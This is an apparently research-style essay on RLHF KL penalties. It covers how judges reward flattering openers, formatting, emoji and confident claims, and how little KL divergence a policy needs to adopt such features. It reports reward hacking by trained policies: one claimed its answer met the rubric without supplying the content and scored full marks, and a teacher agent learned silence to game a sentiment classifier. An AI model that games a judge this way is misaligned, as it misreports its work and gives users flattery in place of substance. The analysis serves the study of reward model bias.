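# Judge-favored features that cost little KL divergence from the reference model

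## The KL penalty and the features it is meant to restrain

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write responses that people prefer. An automatic scorer grades the model's responses, and the training algorithm shifts the model's probabilities toward those that scored well. Because the scorer only approximates what people want, most RLHF recipes also subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model drifts from an earlier version of itself. Researchers usually measure this drift by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The penalty works well at keeping the model from producing nonsense, but it is much less clear that it can keep the model from opening every answer with a compliment.

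### Training against a judge

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic recipe. Developers first teach a pretrained model to follow instructions, mostly by having it imitate example responses (supervised fine-tuning). They then collect human preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimize the language model against the reward model. Lambert describes preference tuning as largely about style, along with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Training is therefore meant to change how the model writes, and a penalty that blocked every change of style would prevent this.

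A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained theirs so that the difference between two summaries' scores predicts the log odds that a person prefers the first. If the first scores one point higher, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is about 73%. Other training methods replace or supplement the reward model with a second language model prompted to grade responses. Here, "judge" means either kind of model.

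The model in training is the policy, a term from reinforcement learning; here it means a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference model is a frozen model that supplies the point of comparison, usually the supervised fine-tuned model from which the policy itself started. Training then looks for the policy that maximizes

expected score − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

where the expectation runs over training prompts and the policy's own responses to them. The coefficient β sets the price of drift, in points of score per unit of KL. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. The price means little without the scale of the scores: doubling every score and doubling β leaves the best policy exactly where it was.

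### KL divergence over a whole response

For a prompt x, write π(y | x) for the probability that the policy gives to a complete response y, and ref(y | x) for the reference model's probability of the same response. Then

KL(π ‖ ref) = the average of ln [π(y | x) / ref(y | x)] over responses y drawn from π

and the figure for a training run is the average of this over prompts.

Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probability of a response is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens so far. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

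ln [π(y | x) / ref(y | x)] = Σₜ ln [π(token t | x, earlier tokens) / ref(token t | x, earlier tokens)]

KL is the sum of per-token terms, averaged over the policy's responses. A term is negative when the policy writes a token that training has made less likely. But after any text, the term's average over the policy's possible next tokens is never negative.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that training code usually applies the judge's score once, at the end of the response, but applies the KL penalty at each token. A token that has the same probability under the trained model and the reference model adds nothing to the penalty.

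With natural logarithms, the unit of KL is the nat. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.05 and the policy gives it 0.5. The ratio is 10, so writing that token contributes ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. A ratio of about 2.7 contributes one nat.

The KL penalty is an average over text the policy generates, so the order of the two distributions matters. Lambert explains that this direction of KL heavily penalizes a policy for putting substantial probability on text that is unlikely under the reference model.

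### Why the penalty exists

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used the penalty in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the first RLHF work on language models, borrowing it from earlier research on dialogue agents. They wanted it to keep the policy's output varied and to keep the policy in the range where the reward model's scores were valid. In their style tasks, labelers judged only whether a continuation was, for example, positive and happy, and the team also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

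They also trained a model without the KL penalty. Its task was to write positive continuations of passages from novels, and the judge was a classifier trained on product reviews. For one passage after another, the model produced the same run of disconnected words, full of "instantly" and "easily", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. Replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for variety produced different gibberish with about the same score.

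A KL penalty is well suited to stopping a policy from writing nonsense strings. Continuations in that experiment were 24 tokens long. If the reference model gave each token of a nonsense string a probability of 1 in 1,000, a policy that always wrote the string would have a KL divergence of 24 × 6.9, or about 166 nats, from the reference. When Ziegler and colleagues trained on human judgments of style, they held their policies to 6 or 10 nats.

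Later accounts give the same rationale. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and from writing summaries too different from those the reward model had seen in training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes the danger as a collapse onto narrow, high-scoring responses that exploit the reward model's errors.

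### How developers set β

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KL values, which made the runs hard to compare. So for some experiments they chose a target KL and used a controller to adjust β. The controller changed β by at most 2% per update, raising it when measured KL was above the target and lowering it when KL was below. For summarization they fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

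In *Lecture 10* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert describes modern practice as a return to a small, fixed β, and gives 0.05 as the current default in the open-source training code open-instruct. In the book's November 2026 edition, he still counts a KL penalty against a reference model as part of most RLHF implementations.

Many recipes for training reasoning have no KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University for training models on mathematics, drops it on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. It also checks final answers by rule instead of using a learned judge, because reward models are prone to exploitation. In *APO* (2025), which deals with models that reason about images as well as text, the run without a penalty was ahead on reasoning tasks at most training steps but consistently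 behind on general benchmarks.

Recipes for agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, have also dropped the KL penalty. Lambert reports that GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up improvement, and that Moonshot AI's Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have no reference policy. In TMax, a recipe for terminal agents that Lambert helped develop, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered reward, so the final version sets β to zero. These teams worry more about drift between the model being updated and the slightly older copy that generates its training samples.

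The penalty therefore survives mainly where a learned judge scores open-ended writing. That is also where stylistic habits can earn points.

### Best-of-n sampling and direct preference optimization

A developer can also optimize against a judge without training anything. In best-of-n sampling, the reference model writes n responses and the developer keeps the one that the judge scores highest. Selection of this kind defines a new policy, and the standard formula for its distance from the reference is

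KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula can be derived from ranks. Let u be the share of the reference model's responses that score below a given response, so that u is uniform between 0 and 1 for a random response. The best of n responses has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so selection multiplies the probability of a response at rank u by that factor. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected responses. Since ln u averages −1/n over those responses, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

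Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula gives an upper bound and that the true KL can be far lower. The bound is nearly exact when each response is so improbable that n samples will almost never contain a repeat, as with long free-form answers. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. As n increases, the formula grows without limit, but the true KL never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats.

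*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which aims at the same KL-penalized objective but trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. As in RLHF, β sets how strongly training holds the policy to the reference model, but DPO never subtracts a measured KL from a score.

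Some published figures give a sense of scale, though all are for short texts. The first two rows cover 24-token continuations, and the rest cover summaries of fewer than about 50 tokens.

| Policy | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, descriptive style, controller | 6 (target) |
| Ziegler and colleagues, positive sentiment, controller | 10 (target) |
| Stiennon and colleagues, β = 0.10 | 3.8 |
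| Stiennon and colleagues, β = 0.07 | 9.4 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, β = 0.05 | 19.0 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, best of 8 | 1.2 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, best of 64 | 3.2 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, best of 512 | 5.2 |

The three runs with different β used the same reward model and the same starting model. Halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 multiplied the final KL by five, so β is a poor guide to how far a run will drift. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) suggests viewing KL as a resource to be spent. A run's KL budget is the amount of KL it may use, or the amount it ends up using.

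### Judge-favored features

A judge-favored feature is a recognizable property of a response that raises the judge's score without making the response better. Typical candidates are a flattering opener, markdown headers, emoji and confident phrasing. Whether one qualifies depends on the response. Headers, for example, can help a reader follow a long set of instructions but don't improve a two-sentence reply. A feature's bonus, b, is the amount it adds to the judge's score when all else is equal. Its base rate, p, is the share of the reference model's responses that already show it.

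*GLM-5* (2026), the model's technical report, describes scalar reward models as more susceptible than the other parts of its scoring system to policies that exploit superficial patterns. The GLM-5 team still uses them in general chat training because their signal is steady and makes training efficient, but combines them with written rules and language-model graders. The team also adds responses written by human experts, because it observed that training on model-generated text alone tends to produce verbose, formulaic writing.

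As a running example, suppose a user asks a question and the model writes a 500-token answer. The reference model opens such answers with "Great question!" 10% of the time, so p = 0.10. The judge scores answers with this opener slightly higher, even though it doesn't improve the rest of the answer.

Neither of the original reasons for the penalty applies strongly here. The opener is fluent English, and the reward model was probably trained on many examples of it, since one in ten of the reference model's answers begins that way. The policy can therefore earn the judge's mistaken bonus with familiar text, which the penalty does little to discourage.

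The first part of the claim is that features like this fit within a small KL budget. A policy could open every answer with "Great question!" and then continue as the reference model would after the same opener. Its total KL divergence would be about 2.3 nats, less than that of any trained policy in the table. Gao and colleagues argued more generally, in passing and without an experiment, that a very small but well-aimed change to a policy could substantially alter its behavior within a small KL budget.

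The KL figure also does not reveal whether a policy has picked up features the judge favors. KL adds up every change in probability, whether or not the change helps the reader. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can also drift in ways that raise neither the judge's score nor true quality. A policy that has learned to answer more accurately and one that has adopted a compliment and a few emoji could both have a KL of 5 nats.

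## How much judges reward openers, formatting, emoji and confident phrasing

A feature's bonus is a property of the judge, so researchers can measure it without training a policy. They edit a response to add or remove the feature, leave the rest alone, and compare the judge's scores for the two versions. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines an unbiased judge as one whose expected score stays the same when an edit preserves the response's facts and logic. The average change in score is then the feature's bonus, b.

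Few experiments report b itself. Most report how often a judge prefers the version with the feature, or how often the feature reverses a verdict. These rates are good evidence that a preference exists, but weaker evidence of how many points the feature is worth.

### Matched pairs

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested seven judges on six surface patterns. They collected responses showing each pattern from several open models, then made a second version of each response with the pattern removed. This gave them 200 pairs per pattern, with the two versions in each pair differing only in that pattern. The table shows how often each judge preferred the version with the pattern, counting a tie as half, so an indifferent judge would score 50%.

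| Judge | Bold text | Emoji | Exclamation marks | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 86.75 | 80.5 | 88.75 |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 99.25 | 97.25 | 77.75 | 85 |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 97 | 70.5 | 64.25 | 47.75 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98 | 55 | 34.5 | 28.5 |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5 | 28 | 38 | 30.5 |
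| Zephyr-Beta-Mistral-7B | 37.5 | 26.5 | 72 | 21 |

These judges are now outdated, but they show how much a bonus depends on the judge. Six of the seven favored bold text, but the judges disagreed on emoji. Skywork-Critic nearly always preferred responses with emoji, while FsfairX preferred the version without them 85% of the time. Whether training rewards a policy for adding emoji or dropping them would therefore depend on which of these two judges is used.

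Reducing one preference can also strengthen another. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained on data meant to correct several known biases. It favored bold text less than FsfairX did, but the preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

The affirmative pattern is the closest to a stock opener. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the response begins with "Sure, here are five countries" instead of going straight to the list. GPT-4 Turbo favored responses with this tone, but ArmoRM scored the version without it higher in 71.5% of pairs.

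None of these patterns isolates the effect of a compliment such as "Great question!", but there is indirect evidence that developers worry about it. When Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on subjective tasks such as creative writing, the model compared pairs of its own outputs using written rubrics. According to DigitalOcean, those rubrics included rules against initial praise and against justification. Such rules make sense if a judge would otherwise reward or tolerate these habits, but they don't show how large the reward would be.

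### How little data creates a preference

A reward model can learn to favor a format from very few examples. Zhang and colleagues took response pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset rated by GPT-4, and removed every example that contained the pattern under study. A reward model trained on the rest preferred lists 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the preferred response had a list and the rejected one did not. Adding 0.14% of such data raised the preference for lists to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%.

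Biasing the reward model toward bold text took slightly more data but had a larger effect. Its preference for bold text rose from 57.5% to 61% with 0.14% biased data, and to 88% with 0.7%. The model favored bold text before any biased data was added, even though it had seen none in its preference data, so deleting examples of a feature doesn't guarantee a neutral judge.

The full dataset had 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500 examples. Ordinary preference data could easily contain that many accidental associations between a format and a good answer. Policies trained against biased reward models used more bold text and lists.

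### More recent judges

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested whether five language-model judges, three of them from 2025, preferred markdown to plain prose. Both versions had the same content, and Soumik averaged the results over the order in which the judge saw them. The score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose, so zero means no preference and +1 means that markdown always won.

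Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76 on formatting bias, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 +0.68 and Llama 3.3-70B +0.40. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at +0.10. With ties counted as half, these scores correspond to win rates between 55% and 88%. For four of the five judges, formatting mattered far more than response order, an older and better-known bias that had almost vanished.

Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict lowered its preference for markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. But adding a scoring rubric to this prompt and repeating the comparison with the order of the responses swapped raised Claude's figure to 0.73. The size of a bonus therefore depends on both the model and the prompt.

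In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a tougher test of whether a feature can make a judge prefer the worse response. They took pairs of responses that people had ranked and had a language model rewrite each pair so that the worse response gained the feature and the better one lost it. The table gives the percentage of each judge's originally correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewrite. "Sycophancy" here covers flattering the user and agreeing with the user's mistakes.

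| Judge | Attractive formatting | Assertive wording | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.1 | 5.9 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.6 | 11.6 | 9.2 |
| o4-mini | 13.7 | 10.3 | 14.8 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 12.2 | 9.0 | 11.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 20.4 | 6.3 | 13.7 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 50.2 | 28.1 | 16.6 |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 53.2 | 68.4 | 45.4 |

The first four are general-purpose models that judge by following a prompt, the next two are reward models, and Prometheus is a language model fine-tuned for grading. Newer and stronger judges did better, but formatting still overturned at least one in nine correct verdicts for every judge. Accuracy on unedited pairs was a poor predictor of how often edits flipped a judge's correct verdicts. One reward model matched Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama's accuracy of 83%, but its correct verdicts flipped twice as often across all kinds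 of edit.

These percentages may be too high or too low. They may be too high because any rewrite can change a close verdict. Across all twelve kinds of edit, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts became wrong, but 291 of its wrong verdicts became correct, even though the edits were meant to have the opposite effect. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the counts were 1,087 and 118, which is a much clearer sign of bias.

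However, Zhou and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check that the human ranking still held after each rewrite, and they discarded pairs where Gemini disagreed with that ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro favored markdown the most of the five judges Soumik tested. The test may therefore have excluded some of the pairs in which formatting was most persuasive.

### Confidence and claims of correctness

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how reward models respond to stated confidence by adding one line to otherwise identical responses. The prompt asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 10, and the team appended a random score of 7 to 10 to one copy and 0 to 3 to the other. ArmoRM and a DPO-trained model, which can also act as a reward model, both consistently favored the copy with the high rating, whether the response was the better or the worse one in its original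 pair.

ArmoRM was also tested on matched pairs, where it gave lower scores for exclamation marks and for an affirmative tone. A judge can evidently penalize an eager tone and still reward a high number after the word "Confidence", so the different features covered by "confident phrasing" need to be measured separately.

Claims in a response about its own quality are a more serious problem. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models on open-ended science questions using a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a judge marks as met or unmet. Late in one run, the policy often stated that its answer was correct, complete or well organized without supplying the content.

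One prompt asked for a derivation of a Boltzmann distribution, a formula from statistical physics. The policy's response described the steps in general terms, stated that the answer was at least 7,000 words long, and ended by saying it met the rubric criteria. The judge, Qwen3-32B, gave it a score of 1.000. A response from a differently trained model included actual formulas and received 0.648.

The researchers searched 4,096 responses from this stage of training for such claims and flagged 3,082 of them. They had the same judge grade the flagged responses again, with instructions to give no credit for bare claims and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met. The mean score over all 4,096 responses fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Removing credit where the quotation was missing or empty lowered it further, to 0.40.

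Only the flagged responses' scores changed, so those responses lost an average of about 0.54 points each on regrading. That is a large drop on a scale where full marks are 1, but it isn't a bonus measured from matched pairs. The policy had already spent 600 training steps learning what this judge would accept, so its responses show the judge near its worst. The new instructions may also have been stricter with honest answers. The same procedure lowered the differently trained model's mean only from 0.894 to 0.889, but just 1.7% of that model's responses were flagged and regraded, so the comparison reveals little about how the new instructions treat ordinary answers.

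A stronger judge would probably have been less lenient. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges' rubric decisions with the majority vote of three frontier models. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is related to Wang and colleagues' judge, gave credit that the majority denied in 31% to 37% of decisions, compared with about 4% for GPT-5.

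### From a win rate to a score gap

To predict whether a penalized policy will adopt a feature, one needs its bonus in points of score, the units in which β prices drift. The log-odds rule behind reward-model training, known as the Bradley–Terry model, suggests a conversion. If the version with the feature wins with probability w, then

score gap = ln [w / (1 − w)]

When win rates are converted to log-odds, 50% gives a gap of zero. The 89.5% win rate for bold text with GPT-4 Turbo as judge gives a gap of about 2.1 points, and the 15% win rate for emoji with FsfairX gives −1.7, a penalty.

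The formula assumes that the judge's verdicts are random in a particular way and that the feature is worth the same in every pair. A reward model's verdicts aren't random, since it gives the same response the same score each time. If it always adds 0.01 points for a header, the version with the header wins 100% of matched pairs, and the formula returns an infinite gap. The same happens if it always adds 5 points.

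For a deterministic judge, the win rate reflects how consistent the bonus is. If the score difference across pairs follows a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, the win rate depends only on the ratio m/s. ArmoRM's 98% for bold text would then mean that m is about twice s, but both could be hundredths of a point or whole points.

A feature can affect a judge's scores even when its win rate is near 50%. ArmoRM scored the emoji version higher in 55% of pairs and the plain version higher in 45%, with no ties, so emoji changed the score in every pair. A policy that learned where emoji raise the score could use them only there.

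With prompted judges, the estimated gap also depends on how ties are counted. In Zhang and colleagues' test of emoji, GPT-4 Turbo chose the emoji version in 73.5% of pairs, called the rest ties, and never chose the plain version. Counting each tie as half a win gives a log-odds gap of 1.9, while leaving ties out makes it infinite. For bold text, the two methods give 2.1 and 4.4.

The better approach is to score both versions with the judge and prompt that training will use, then average the difference. Zhou and colleagues report something close to this for two Skywork reward models. The edits reduced the better response's average lead by 0.35 points with one model (from 4.36 to 4.01) and by 0.61 with the other (from 9.15 to 8.54), although both models had the same overall flip rate of 11.4%. These figures pool nine kinds of edit and combine the worse response's gain with the better response's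 loss, so they don't measure the bonus for any single feature.

### When a style preference is an error

Bold text and lists can make an answer easier to use, so a judge that rewards them may be correct. Matched pairs rule out the possibility that the formatted response simply had better content, but they don't show whether readers benefit from the layout. A judge's preference for formatting is a mistake only to the extent that it exceeds the preference of readers.

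Soumik checked whether people share this preference by showing two people 30 of the markdown pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, four of the five judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. The gap between the people and the judge at 97% is hard to explain as shared taste. The gap is less certain for the judge at 73%, because the 95% confidence interval for the human rate would run from about 44% to 70% even if all 60 judgments were independent.

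Larger datasets of human choices show a similar pattern but are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues examined about 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. Winning responses more often had bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, so people seem to share some of the judges' preferences. GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger, and it also favored emoji and links, which people did not. But the competing answers came from different models and differed in many ways besides format, so answers with lists may have won because they were more thorough.

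Some of these preferences are errors regardless of taste. A high confidence rating is useful only if the answer is correct and harmful otherwise, so a judge that prefers high ratings even on wrong answers is making an error. A statement that the response meets the rubric doesn't help someone who asked for a derivation. Favoring formatting is also an error when it outweighs substance. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 ranked a more rigorous answer to a trigonometry problem above a looser one, then reversed the ranking once the looser one had bold text. They chose the example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

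Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model can judge well without favoring formatting. They trained one with two outputs, pushing one to track the amount of bold text and lists and the other to ignore it. The preference for bold text fell from 89% to 50.5%, and for lists from 92.5% to 53%. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, accuracy changed by about one point or less in three categories and rose by more than four points in the fourth, reasoning. The reward model could therefore stop rewarding formatting without becoming worse at judging everything else. The result can't show that formatting is useless to readers, because the team had removed test pairs in which only one response used bold text or lists.

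## How much KL divergence it costs to make a feature common

Suppose training raises the share of answers that open with "Great question!" from 10% to 90%. The minimum KL divergence this requires depends only on those two rates, not on how long the answers are or whether readers like the opener.

### Splitting KL by whether the feature appears

Let p be the feature's base rate, as before, and let q be the share of the policy's responses that show it. For a response y with the feature,

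π(y) = q × π(y | feature) and ref(y) = p × ref(y | feature)

so the log ratio has two parts:

ln [π(y) / ref(y)] = ln (q/p) + ln [π(y | feature) / ref(y | feature)]

For a response without the feature, 1 − q and 1 − p take the place of q and p. Averaging over the policy's responses gives

KL(π ‖ ref) = q ln (q/p) + (1 − q) ln [(1 − q)/(1 − p)]
 + q × (KL among responses with the feature)
 + (1 − q) × (KL among responses without it)

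This is the chain rule for KL divergence. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) use the same split to estimate how often a model produces a rare output. They train a copy of the model to produce that output more often, then work back to its frequency in the original.

The top line of the formula measures how far the feature's frequency has moved. The other lines measure every other change, such as answers becoming longer or friendlier after the opener. They are never negative, and they are zero if the policy writes exactly as the reference model would, given that the feature is present or absent. The KL cost of moving a feature from rate p to rate q is therefore

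cost = q ln (q/p) + (1 − q) ln [(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

If the feature becomes universal, q = 1 and the cost is ln (1/p).

Sampling from the reference model and discarding every response without the feature reaches this minimum for a universal feature. Filtering multiplies the probability of each remaining response by 1/p, so their relative frequencies don't change. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) applies a classical result that every other policy that always shows the feature has a higher KL divergence from the reference model. The KL divergence of any policy that always shows the feature is ln(1/p) plus its KL divergence from the filtered policy.

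### What common and rare features cost

The table gives the minimum cost, in nats, of raising a feature to a given rate.

| Base rate | To 50% | To 90% | To 99% | To 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.51 | 1.76 | 2.22 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 1.61 | 3.82 | 4.50 | 4.61 |
| 0.01% | 3.91 | 7.96 | 9.06 | 9.21 |

Raising the opener from 10% to 90% of answers takes 1.76 nats of KL divergence, and raising it to 100% takes another 0.54. Each tenfold drop in a feature's base rate adds only 2.30 nats to the divergence needed to make it universal. Ziegler and colleagues' target of 6 nats would be enough to put a feature in every response even if the reference model shows it only once in 400.

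Removing an uncommon feature adds little KL divergence. A policy that never used the opener found in 10% of the reference model's responses could have a KL divergence from that model of as little as 0.11 nats. If most of the reference model's responses have no emoji, a judge that penalizes emoji can therefore eliminate them with less KL divergence than a judge that favors them would need to make them universal.

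Some judge-favored features are already common before training. In *Creative Priming* (2026), the reference model, a version of Qwen3-8B, used lists in 43% of its responses on NoveltyBench, a test of how varied a model's answers are. Training with DARLING doubled this to 86%, and training with DGRPO cut it to 0.5%. By the formula, these large changes required only about 0.40 and 0.53 nats, respectively. Both methods also changed the length of responses, so their actual KL must have been higher.

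These calculations use one base rate for all prompts, which understates the KL divergence needed. Suppose the reference model uses an opener in 19% of answers to one half of the prompts and 1% of answers to the other half. The average is still 10%, but making the opener universal takes 1.66 nats on the first half and 4.61 on the second, for an average of 3.13. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) proves a general inequality, which implies that putting average rates into the formula never overstates the average KL. The result also extends to features that vary by degree. If a feature is the share of a response's lines that are bullet points, its average values under the two models can replace p and q.

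When features tend to occur together in the reference model's answers, making them all universal can add less KL divergence than the sum of what each would add alone. Suppose emoji appear in 5% of the reference model's answers overall, but in 20% of those that open with "Great question!" Once every answer has the opener, making emoji universal adds ln 5, or 1.61 nats, instead of the 3.00 nats it would add without the opener.

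### Cost depends on rarity, not length

Averaged over a 500-token answer, 2.30 nats is 0.0046 nats per token. A developer who watches only the per-token figure could easily conclude that the model has barely drifted, even if it now includes a compliment in every answer. For this reason, *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) advises developers to think in terms of total KL.

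A long feature can take as little KL divergence to make universal as a short one. Adding a 60-word disclaimer to every answer, when it already ends 10% of the reference model's answers, takes 2.30 nats, the same as for the much shorter opener. Once the disclaimer has begun, the reference model already assigns high probability to most of its remaining words, so they add little KL divergence.

Making a single word common can require much more KL divergence. In short samples from GPT-2, an early language model, Khalifa and colleagues found "US" in about 7 samples per 1,000 and "amusing" in about 6 per 100,000. Putting "US" in every sample would require at least 5.0 nats, and "amusing" at least 9.7.

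The per-token terms add up to the same total. Suppose the reference model starts an answer with "Great" 12.5% of the time and follows that word with "question!" 80% of the time, so 10% of its answers start with "Great question!" (This treats "question!" as one token for simplicity.) A policy that always writes both has a term of ln 8, or 2.08 nats, for the first token and ln 1.25, or 0.22 nats, for the second. The terms for the other 498 tokens can be zero.

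Length does affect how easily training can reach the minimum KL divergence. To make a feature appear in every response with the least KL divergence, the policy must multiply each token's probability by the chance that the feature will eventually appear if that token comes next, divided by the chance before that token. For an opener, this changes only the first few conditional probabilities. The rest stay the same because the feature is already certain to be present.

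Making a word more common when it could appear anywhere in the output requires small, coordinated changes at many positions. Yang and colleagues note that calculating the exact probabilities means summing over every possible continuation, which for GPT-2 is about 10⁴⁷ continuations even when the output is only ten tokens long. If an opener and a word have the same base rate, making them equally common requires the same minimum KL divergence, but training can get close to that minimum much more easily for the opener.

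### Repetition gets cheaper

A repeated feature can add a lot of KL divergence if each occurrence counts separately. Suppose a policy learns to put an emoji at ten places in every answer. If the reference model had an independent 5% chance of an emoji at each place, the KL divergence would be 10 × ln 20, or about 30 nats.

But text isn't independent in this way, since a writer who has just used an emoji is likely to use another. Suppose the chance is 5% for the first emoji and 80% for each later one, provided that all the previous places have one. The cost is then

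ln 20 + 9 × ln 1.25 = 3.0 + 2.0 = 5.0 nats

Calculating from the base rate gives the same answer. Ten emoji in a row now have a probability of 0.05 × 0.8⁹, or about 0.67%, and ln(1/0.0067) is about 5.0. The first emoji accounts for more than half of the total.

The 80% is illustrative, but language models do learn this kind of dependence. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) counted words in a pretraining corpus and found that the more often a word had already appeared in a text, the more likely it was to appear again. A model trained to predict such text learns the same pattern. In a demonstration from *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), a model read one sentence over and over, and the probabilities it gave to the sentence's words quickly leveled off near certainty. Exact repetition is an extreme case, and emoji scattered through an answer probably reinforce one another less.

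Cohen and colleagues observed the same effect in training. They fine-tuned an agent to play a teacher in a chat, with the open model Mixtral as both the reference model and the student. The agent received more reward when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. The team built a fixed limit on total KL divergence into the policy, 10 or 20 nats per 256-token episode, instead of using an ordinary penalty.

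The agent learned to say nothing, and the student then tended to say nothing too. The classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few silent turns. After those, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no KL. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fit more rewarded replies into the episode and again added KL roughly once. A limit of 10 nats was too low for that change, and the agent produced silence less reliably.

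The team also ran longer episodes with the same total budgets, which lowered the KL per token. If per-token KL determined how much the agent's behavior changed, silence should have become less frequent. It stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with a budget of 20.

### What a KL budget restrains

A limit on KL does restrict behavior that the reference model almost never shows. Gerchinovitz and colleagues derive a simple bound from the cost formula. Expanding the logarithms gives

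cost = q ln (1/p) + [q ln q + (1 − q) ln (1 − q)] + (1 − q) ln [1/(1 − p)]

The part in square brackets is never below −ln 2, the value it takes at q = 0.5, and the last term is never negative. The cost is therefore at least q ln (1/p) − ln 2. If the policy's total KL is K nats, it follows that

q ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln (1/p)

For a behavior with a base rate of one in ten billion, ln(1/p) is 23.03, so a policy with a KL of 10 nats can show that behavior in at most 10.69/23.03, or about 46%, of its responses. The exact KL formula also gives about 46%, so the bound is tight here. The bound sets no limit for common features, since with 10 nats and a base rate of 10% it gives a maximum well above 100%. Ten nats are enough to make any behavior universal if its base rate is at least one in 22,000.

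A limit on KL protects less than it may seem to, even against extremely rare behavior. The 2.30 nats that would make a 10% opener universal could instead raise a behavior from one in ten billion responses to about 12%. KL is an average, so a policy can do something very improbable under the reference model as long as it doesn't do it too often. A finite KL rules out only behavior with a base rate of exactly zero, as Cohen and colleagues note, and language models normally give every token at least a tiny probability.

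A rare feature here is one that the reference model rarely produces. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who repeatedly answered a student's remarks with silence, but their agent often did this within 10 nats of KL divergence from Mixtral. A model trained to imitate people can give strange but simple behavior a higher probability than people do, so a policy can adopt that behavior with less KL divergence than human data would suggest. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose plain Mixtral's transcripts over the 10-nat agent's about 85% of the time.

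Making a feature common takes more KL divergence the rarer it is in the reference model, whether the feature is good or bad. Khalifa and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 that wrote biographies, 7.4% of them about women. Raising that share to half would take at least 0.65 nats, slightly more than raising a flattering opener from 10% to half of all answers. If the reference model produces a correct solution to a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts, always giving that solution takes 9.21 nats, four times as much as always using the flattering opener.

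### Training spends more than the minimum

These KL values are all minimums, and a policy that adopts a feature in a narrow way diverges further from the reference model. For example, a policy that always flatters with the same sentence must raise the probability of that sentence, which has a much lower base rate than flattery in general. In the chain-rule formula, the excess appears in the KL term for responses that have the feature.

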